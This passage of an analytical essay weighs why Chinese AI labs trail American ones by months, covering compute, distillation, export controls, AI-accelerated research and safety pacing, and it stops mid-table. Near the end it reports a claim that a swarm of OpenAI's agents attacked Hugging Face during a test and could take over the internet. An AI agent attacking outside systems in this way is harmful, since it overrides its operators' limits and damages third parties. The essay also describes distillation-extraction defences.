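The observed lag of 6.5 months is near the low end of the table. The national ratio and a sixfold gain would account for almost all of it. But the national ratio is the least suitable of the four, since a country's chips also serve banks, shops and universities. The ratio between labs is probably the best guide to how quickly a lab can improve, because it includes compute for experiments, which help labs find new methods.

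Adding up the effects in months also assumes that each input multiplies compute by a fixed factor, when in practice the value of one input depends on the others. For example, distilled examples spare a lab wasted RL attempts, which matters less to a lab with plenty of chips. CNAS argues that distillation frees scarce compute for other uses, so losing either distillation or chips makes the other more valuable. A lab that lost both could fall behind by more than the sum of the two separate estimates.

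Chinese and American contributions also can't be cleanly separated. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish domestic chips, researchers and data from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to develop its training software, and any resulting gains would appear in benchmark results as Alibaba's own better engineering.

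Trends in those results don't settle the matter either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a think tank that wants to protect the American lead, shows the gap on Epoch's index falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

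### What holds under every assumption

Even with the slowest catch-up rate and fixed compute, a 16-fold compute gap amounts to a lag of about two and a half years, and at faster rates the lag can shrink to six months. Compute can therefore be very important even if the lag is short. Chinese labs also don't have to close the whole gap through distillation or better engineering, because methods available to everyone close part of it while they follow.

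American chips shorten the lag under every assumption. If ChinaTalk's count is right, losing them would add from 2.5 months at the 60-fold rate with growing compute to 12 months at the threefold rate with fixed compute. Distillation has no similar minimum effect, because at the highest rates the lag may be explainable without it. At the threefold rate with fixed compute, even a fourfold gain from distillation would leave a factor of about two unexplained. The claim that distillation accounts for half the difference is plausible only with assumptions from the middle of the range.

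Better data could narrow the range. Outsiders don't know how DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba divide their compute. If American labs disclosed the training compute of their older models, researchers could measure catch-up efficiency without relying so much on Grok and Llama. They could also fit separate rates for models trained with and without other models' outputs if labs were open about their data.

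ByteDance is a useful comparison because its founder has ruled out distillation. If its models fall further behind those of Alibaba, which has similar resources, the difference would give a rough idea of how much distillation helps. The restrictions of autumn 2026 are less informative because two of them tightened at about the same time. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek is struggling with American labs' efforts to hide their models' reasoning. If Chinese labs as a whole fell further behind, that wouldn't show which restriction was the cause.

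## Whether labs that follow can take the lead

Chinese labs can follow with less compute partly because American labs have already found out what works. They get this help only while they are behind, so it can explain a short lag without implying that the lag will ever reach zero. Epoch AI points out that copying other labs' methods and training on their models mainly help a lab catch up. A lab can pass the frontier only by inventing better methods. Catching up still matters, because a lab that is nearly level needs a smaller invention to get ahead.

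### How ideas spread between labs

Researchers publish papers and blog posts, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. When a lab releases a model's weights, anyone can study the model's design. ChinaTalk also lists espionage and gossip at San Francisco house parties as ways that knowledge spreads between labs.

Sometimes just knowing that something works is enough to help a lab catch up. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the popular story that other runners soon broke four minutes once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. If a lab has ten plausible ideas that take equally long to test, and only one works, testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average to find it, compared with one test for a lab that knows which idea worked for a rival.

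Reasoning models are the clearest case of labs following quickly. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it kept the training recipe secret, but everyone could see that a model trained with RL to think at length did far better on hard problems. Several labs, including DeepSeek, built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

It helped that the method didn't require a better pre-trained model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by pre-training loss, the average prediction error that pre-training minimises. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. The three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress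 at the frontier's recent pace, though pre-training loss barely changed. A lab that already had a model like GPT-4o could therefore make most of the same gain through RL, as DeepSeek did with V3.

Followers still have to work out the details through their own experiments. Epoch AI cites research finding that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that gains of this size from other firms' discoveries could offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

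Ideas also flow from China to the United States. DeepSeek published GRPO and latent attention, and any American lab can use them. The exchange is uneven because American researchers can study Kimi K3's open weights, while Chinese researchers can see only Claude's answers.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes Chinese labs' lag to timing, based on conversations with people in the industry in Beijing in early 2026. They said that an American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert examples that the seller can't offer to anyone else for one or two months. Chinese labs then allegedly buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. Some also said that many Chinese labs build on DeepSeek's open models, and that waiting for the next one can be better than spending months on their own experiments.

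These are anecdotes, and AI Proem itself points out that the technical reports on Kimi and GLM describe much original work. If the anecdotes are even partly right, though, much of the lag comes from waiting for exclusive deals to end and then training on the data. A Chinese lab can shorten that lag, but it can't buy a dataset before an American lab has commissioned it.

### The imitation debate in China

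Some heads of Chinese labs worry about this themselves. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation it would "forever be a follower", according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. DeepSeek itself took its direction from abroad. A source told the newsletter that the company had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't come out in 2022.

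ByteDance has gone furthest in acting on the worry. It had distilled from OpenAI's products before it banned distillation from closed models in 2023. In the summer of 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the Seed team not to distil any other company's models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang reasoned that copying Claude's existing abilities could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. He also told staff that AI needs "long-termism and delayed gratification", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

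The Information gave a different motive, which was to avoid angering the White House. American officials were by then threatening sanctions against companies that distil. Both motives may have played a part in 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the original ban came years before those threats.

ByteDance employees named the refusal to distil as one reason their models trailed those of other Chinese labs, and the argument over whether to drop the policy flared up whenever a Chinese rival released a strong open model, according to *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company monitors staff use of other firms' models to enforce the rule. So far ByteDance has shown that refusing to distil slows a lab down, but not that it helps a lab to overtake. A company with weaker models also has an obvious reason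 to attribute their weakness to a long-term plan.

Other Chinese lab leaders are pessimistic for different reasons. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, said the gap with the United States may be widening. Tang thinks Chinese researchers have made models more efficient without developing the underlying principles, and wants them to work on raising the "intelligence ceiling". Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team at the start of 2026, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders at 20% or less. Both men had an interest in stressing the chip shortage but little to gain from calling Chinese labs followers.

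AI Under Heaven compares the risk of following to the Soviet Union's decision to copy American microchips exactly, which the historian Chris Miller blames for keeping the country permanently behind. The comparison is loose, since the newsletter credits Chinese labs with leading the world in efficiency research. Its stronger point is that labs in fierce competition, short of chips and good data, find it safer to let someone else test an idea first. A former ByteDance researcher said that some labs distilled from Claude "just to be fast".

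The Communist Party has not taken Zhang's side. On 1 August its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI open to the world, although the Party's latest Five-Year Plan calls for technological self-reliance.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reason to expect a growing American lead is that the leading labs now use their own models to do research. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

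According to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. AI was mostly assisting human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

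Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reached its own conclusions, but from data that Anthropic chose to provide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the details would help a follower a lot. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

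OpenAI has a similar aim and reports "strong progress" towards an AI researcher model that could advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Faster research compounds a compute advantage if research itself depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

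software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, because the extra ideas have to queue for chips. The Indian Express also reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By the formula, 12 times the labour would make progress nearly four times as fast. METR's estimate was half that, so the staff were probably too generous to themselves, or experiments need chips even more than the formula implies.

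Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its compute for experiments to keep up with the extra labour. If so, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, compared with the 80% that Tadepalli takes from METR's report, and chips, which Chinese labs lack, account for more of it.

With equal labour, a lab with 16 times the compute would progress 16^0.45, or about 3.5, times as fast. But AI labour also runs on chips. If labour grew in proportion to compute, the lab would progress 16 times as fast, because the exponents on compute and labour add up to one. Each better method would also let the lab do more with its chips in the next round. Anthropic's *2028* describes this as a compute advantage that "compounds into algorithmic advantage".

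American labs have long had many times the compute of Chinese ones, but so far the capability gap has grown less than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out copying and distillation, which let followers benefit from experiments they didn't run.

Large labs are also better placed to find some methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts saves only a tenth of the compute in a tiny training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A lab that could run only tiny tests might drop the idea.

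If the frontier speeds up, the effect on the gap depends on how much Chinese labs speed up too. Suppose the American lead starts at 8 points on the ECI, or about seven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and the American frontier then speeds up to 28 points a year. The table shows where the labs would stand after one year.

| Chinese pace (points a year) | American lead (points) | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
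|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 21 | 15 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 28 | 8 | 3 months | 3 months |

If Chinese labs reached a pace of 21 points a year, the gap in months, which is the usual measure, would shrink slightly, but the US lead in ability would nearly double. A steady gap of six or seven months is therefore weak evidence that the United States isn't pulling away.

### Why the lead might not compound

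Chinese labs also use AI for research. Moonshot used an early version of K3, and Alibaba used Claude. Anthropic warns in *2028* that continued access to American models for this purpose could bring Chinese labs close to parity.

Labs that follow have older AI assistants, however. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that ratio is even roughly right, a lab whose best assistant is six months out of date gets much less help from it. Running many agents also uses chips, which a lab short of compute has to take from other work.

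Kaplan's figures are more favourable to the followers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithms. Good algorithms are easier to copy than data centres. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than seven times Luong's figure for Qwen3-Max, compared with 33 times for Grok 4. A well-funded Chinese lab could manage training runs of that size.

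But finding better algorithms can still take a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish expects AI-run research on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs stop growing. If that happens, labs that can run more experiments and agents will have the advantage. Outsiders would not see that advantage in estimates of training compute, and followers would have less to copy if leading labs redacted their findings as Anthropic did.

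The record so far favors the followers. The measured gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, even though Anthropic, according to METR, had been speeding up since October 2025. Part of the reason may be that the fastest gains are in unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared.

### How a Chinese lab could get ahead

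More chips would help Chinese labs most, but getting them would take the longest. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the small output of Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It is much less certain about later years, because China will have had more time to improve its own chips and the government may decide to spend far more on advanced AI.

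A new method could work sooner. At the 13-fold annual rate implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, a lag of 6.5 months equals a fourfold saving in compute. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold saving from all of K3's improvements. A Chinese lab would need a larger gain than that just to catch up, and the gain would have to be one that American labs didn't already have.

Keeping the lead would be harder than taking it, because American labs could rebuild the method as quickly as others rebuilt o1 and then run it on far more chips. Ho guesses that a new training run takes three months, which is a rough minimum for how long the lead would last. Publishing the weights would shorten the lead, so a Chinese lab that meant to stay ahead would probably have to keep its best model closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-Max.

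Chinese labs can narrow the gap with US labs without making a breakthrough, because ideas spread. If American progress ran into one of the bottlenecks that METR couldn't rule out, Chinese labs would keep learning from what was already public, and the gap would close within months.

### Forecasts and what would test them

Commentators drew opposite conclusions about the gap in autumn 2026. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. On 6 December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) why American models had pulled ahead again. Qi notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 12th on the Artificial Analysis index, down from fourth before the firm changed its tests in late October. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they include more private questions and long engineering tasks,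 and suspects that AI-run research is the new factor behind the American lead. The drop in ranking can't confirm that suspicion, because it came from a change in the tests, not the models.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that people keep describing China as about to win even though evaluations have put its models months behind all year. By contrast, Anthropic's paper *2028* forecasts a US lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the routes by which Chinese labs get American chips and models, and a neck-and-neck race if it doesn't. Anthropic campaigns for those measures and would benefit from them.

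Claude Mythos Preview offers a nearer-term test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* expects Chinese labs to match American models about six months later, which would have meant October for Mythos, announced in April. The text, republished in December, still expected a Chinese equivalent within months. scaling01's trend lines point to March 2027. A Chinese model at that level by the end of winter would support the view that followers keep pace. If none appeared until summer, the case for a compounding lead would be much stronger, especially if the gap in ECI points had also grown.

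Restrictions on chips and on access to Claude could also cause such a delay. The abilities that lag would help identify the cause. Faster research should widen the gap in all areas, including those where Chinese labs never relied on distillation. If the gap widened mainly in coding and agent work, which Chinese labs had learned partly from Claude, lost access would be the more likely cause.

If a Chinese lab introduced a new kind of ability and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed months to rebuild it, as Chinese labs did with o1, that would be evidence that a follower can lead. Zhang Yiming's argument implies that this is more likely to happen at ByteDance than at the labs that distil.

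## What restrictions on chips and model access achieve

Each explanation for the short lag supports a different policy. If Chinese labs stay close because they have American chips, Washington should stop chip smuggling and offshore rental. If they stay close by training on the outputs of American models, American labs should shut distillers out and the government should punish them. People who credit Chinese engineering expect restrictions to achieve little, or even to make Chinese labs more efficient. Johnston and Zegart, who stress talent, want the United States to compete harder for researchers. By the end of 2026, Washington and the American labs had tried the first two policies at nearly the same time.

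### The case for tightening

In its paper *2028*, published in May, Anthropic supports both restrictions. It accepts that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, but thinks that a shortage of compute holds them back and that they have stayed close only by getting around the export controls and distilling American models. It argues that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both routes.

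The paper recommends tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking machines, with more money for enforcement. It also recommends passing a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal and making it easier for American labs to share evidence. Anthropic expects the restrictions on chips and distillation to reinforce each other, because a lab needs a minimum of its own compute to make good use of distilled data. Anthropic would benefit from all of these measures because Claude competes with cheaper Chinese models.

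The formula that converts a compute gap into a lag gives a rough check on the 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its restrictions. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that the compute needed for a given ability falls 13-fold a year. A follower with no other help would then trail by

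ln 11 / ln 13 ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months, just under the bottom of Anthropic's range. At the same rate, a 24-month lead would take a compute ratio of 13², or 169. It would also be possible with a ratio of 11 if the required compute fell only 3.3-fold a year. The top of the range therefore depends on slow catch-up, or on AI research compounding the American lead, which Anthropic does expect.

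Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The statement is credible because it goes against the company's interest by giving the US government a reason to keep withholding the chips.

### The case against

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the United States should keep selling chips to Chinese companies so that they depend more on American technology, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued in 2025 that banning Nvidia's weaker chips would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia has a clear financial interest in these sales. Its Singapore subsidiary, which serves Southeast Asia and records some Chinese and Taiwanese sales, booked $104 billion of revenue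 in 2025. The US government also benefits, collecting a 25% fee on the chips it lets Nvidia sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

CNA reports that leading Chinese labs still rely heavily on Nvidia processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. It is less clear that selling American chips to China preserves this dependence. Anthropic points out that China began its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. Beijing also told companies to hold off buying the H200 when Washington allowed it. The cloud executive Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

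Another objection is that controls teach Chinese labs to do more with less. Anthropic replies that better methods multiply a lab's compute but cannot replace it. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published savings show that scarcity can direct research towards efficiency, but not that either lab would have done worse with more chips.

Kevin Xu, the technology investor who writes Interconnected, doubts that blocking distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, would keep China behind for long. He expects China to build its own data industry, which would be much easier than building the most advanced chipmaking machines, so losing distillation would be a "temporary setback" for the labs that rely on it. Xu, who supports free markets, defends Anthropic's right to refuse customers. But he thinks allowing some distillation might even help a country keep a competitor behind, since distilled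 models tend to stay behind the models they learn from. The Hindustan Times also suggests that American labs may come to regret cutting their rivals off.

Chinese scholars object mainly to the motive behind the US crackdown on distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls the campaign an attempt to constrain a rival and protect American labs' investments, and accuses Washington of double standards. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement with writers who accused it of downloading pirated books. Chinese officials have also rejected the distillation charges. Fudan is a state university, and its essay calls for a new order in AI governance that would give China more say.

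These complaints concern fairness more than whether restrictions work. The essay concedes that American measures could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and leave labs short of high-quality synthetic data, but it expects the pressure to speed up Chinese innovation in the longer run. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who has no stake in Chinese labs, expects a similar sequence for chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he predicted that the performance gap would widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable over time.

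### What Washington and its partners have done

American policy on chips has changed direction several times. The table lists the main measures and where they stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licences for sales of the best chips and chipmaking machines to China | In force, with many revisions |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights | Never enforced, and formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
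| July 2025 | Malaysian permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country | In force |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | In force, though few chips reached the mainland |
| April 2026 | White House memo on distillation, and a House bill against it | The bill had passed committee |
| November 2026 | US licences for large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies | In force, with existing providers given until 17 February 2027 |

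The January rule reversed a policy under which officials presumed they would refuse such sales, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. But the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

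The November rule applies that idea to data centres everywhere. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that American chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 manages about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is

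12,000,000 / (2,000 × 8) = 750 chips

Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, training V3 on 750 chips would have taken about five months instead of 57 days. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used nearly five times as much compute and would have taken about two and a half years, assuming the chips ran at a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed. Labs could still run small experiments under the limit, but they could not pre-train a flagship model.

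The rule treats data centres that share computing work as a single data centre, and it covers access through middlemen. It also applies to chips that a data centre installed years ago if the operator starts renting them to a covered company. The rule applies worldwide, so a Chinese lab cannot avoid it by moving from Malaysia to Europe. It exempts systems used only for commercial recommendation, such as choosing which videos to show.

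A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although American-owned buyers are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Enforcement depends heavily on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. The exporter must keep records of these checks, and if a data centre cannot supply them, that counts as a warning sign.

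In late November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of the largest smuggling allegations, to its Entity List, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

The government has done less to stop distillation, and the labs have done more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. CNAS reports that the bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation. In a memo the next day, the White House promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. According to the Fudan essay, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry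 body they founded with Microsoft for safety research.

CNAS thinks these efforts leave a large gap. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests with the model's developer. If a lab spreads its requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the campaign.

### Measured effects

The clearest effect so far has been on smuggling. Malaysia introduced permits for the movement of U.S.-made AI chips in July 2025, when it faced a 25% American tariff. An analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* thought the trade ministry was trying to avoid American export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, though smugglers may have found other routes.

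Some smugglers were still trying to move chips through Malaysia more than a year later. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers declared as electrical components and bound for another Asian country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* estimates that this trade was worth about $3 billion over 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the intercepted shipment was worth about three days of smuggling.

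Permits also did not stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips that stayed in Malaysia. In October 2026, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would supply 24% of China's compute by the end of that year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, the steps the model writes out before it answers, because distillers value it most. Chinese labs had been accessing this text through a flaw that came to light in August, according to the Hindustan Times.

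The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three new defences. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts. It uses a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block attempts to extract the reasoning. Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and charges for requests that Anthropic refuses. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, the system wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

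Anthropic measured the fall in reasoning tokens extracted, which leaves out any extraction it didn't detect. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, a 90% cut would reduce the roughly 190 million that Anthropic reported in September to about 19 million, still more than all the exchanges in its February report. A 99% cut would leave fewer than two million. Even that could be useful to a lab that picked its questions carefully, since experiments have found large gains from about 1,000 well-chosen examples. Anthropic has said that the measures may not stay effective.

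Anthropic may give up 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result, according to the Hindustan Times. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, that would be $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. The cost is probably lower, because Anthropic's prospectus gave the same range for revenue from all customers who break its terms, only some of whom distill its models.

Defences against distillation do seem to have affected Chinese labs. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on anonymous sources, Moonshot slowed down as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, and it began distilling from Google's and Meta's newest models instead. So far Moonshot has turned to other American models rather than to the Chinese data industry that Xu expects, though two months is hardly enough time for such an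 industry to develop.

Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but a Reuters source said that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Reuters account fits the dates better, because the rule took effect only on 19 November and data centres already renting chips to Zhipu could continue until February.

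The chip rule has at least had quick effects on business. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. CNA reports that bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to supply ByteDance. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. This suggests that Chinese customers were leaving faster than others could replace them.

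### Whether the restrictions widened the gap

The gap looked much wider in late November than in July, but the restrictions can explain little of the widening. New American models had already pushed Kimi K3 down the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its new defences and two months before the chip rule. The index changed its tests in late October, which lowered Chinese scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the frontier again in November.

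Restrictions would most plausibly have widened the gap by delaying releases, since the gap grows until a better Chinese model appears. If GLM-5.5 would have been the best Chinese model, its absence since November has added at most a few weeks to the gap so far. Part of that delay may be unrelated to restrictions, since GLM-5.5 is four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and large new models often run late.

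The effect could be much larger in 2027. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to take 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. A source told Reuters that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch index when it came out. If no Chinese lab had passed K3 by mid-2027, the gap would have grown to about 16 months, well inside Anthropic's range.

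Other Chinese labs would probably pass K3 much sooner, however. The gap between the countries depends on the best Chinese model, so a restriction widens it only if it slows every leading lab. Averages for the whole country also suggest a smaller effect. Losing the 24% of China's compute that the Institute for Progress attributes to remote access would lengthen the lag by

ln(1 / 0.76) / ln 13 ≈ 0.11 years

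or 1.3 months. Moonshot expects to lose at least six because it trains mainly on rented chips abroad, and because pre-training a flagship takes thousands of chips in one place.

Chan expects the two restrictions to affect labs at different times. Blocking distillation affects post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships, while limits on remote compute affect the large pre-training runs. Zhipu's releases in the autumn didn't fully match this pattern. It released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, on 23 November, while its flagship was delayed partly because of the distillation safeguards. A flagship needs post-training too, and Zhipu may have counted on more distilled data for a larger model.

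### What the next Chinese releases would have to show

Chinese labs differ in how much they depend on the chips and the model access that Washington and American companies have restricted. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its processors. ByteDance also rents data-centre capacity abroad, but its founder has ruled out distillation.

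If compute matters most, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance should slip after 17 February, and DeepSeek should hold up better. ByteDance's results would be especially useful, because blocking distillation can't explain a decline at that company. This test wouldn't work if the Commerce Department granted licences freely. The department reviews applications case by case, and in early December outsiders couldn't tell how strict it would be.

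If distillation matters most, the damage should appear earlier and in different places. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's updates this winter should bring smaller gains than their earlier ones, especially in coding and agent work, even though neither lab needs as many rented chips. ByteDance should catch up with them. A quick recovery would support Xu's view, provided the labs used data made in China rather than answers from Gemini or Meta's models.

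The hardest test of the efficiency explanation would be a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chan told VOA that the performance of such models would be the real benchmark, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT moves data to and from its memory at about a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's newest chip, so engineers would have a large gap to make up. If DeepSeek trained a flagship model entirely on such hardware, without new outputs from American models, and still came within seven months of the frontier, that would be strong evidence that engineering and talent can keep Chinese labs close. If the same model arrived a year or more behind, Anthropic's case for tighter restrictions would look much stronger.

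## What the explanations imply for agreements on AI safety

Many people who want a longer American lead hope to use part of it to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

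In his essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that some readers took the essay for marketing. The chief executives of Anthropic's rivals nevertheless supported it.

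The plan works only if democracies slow down by no more than their lead. Beyond that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their present speed, and whether they would depends on why they have been so fast.

### If only American labs slowed

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a lead of 8 points equals about seven months. If American labs halved their pace, Chinese labs would continue at 14 points a year if their progress is home-grown. If they simply follow American labs, they would still reach each American level about seven months later.

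| Chinese progress | American lead at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
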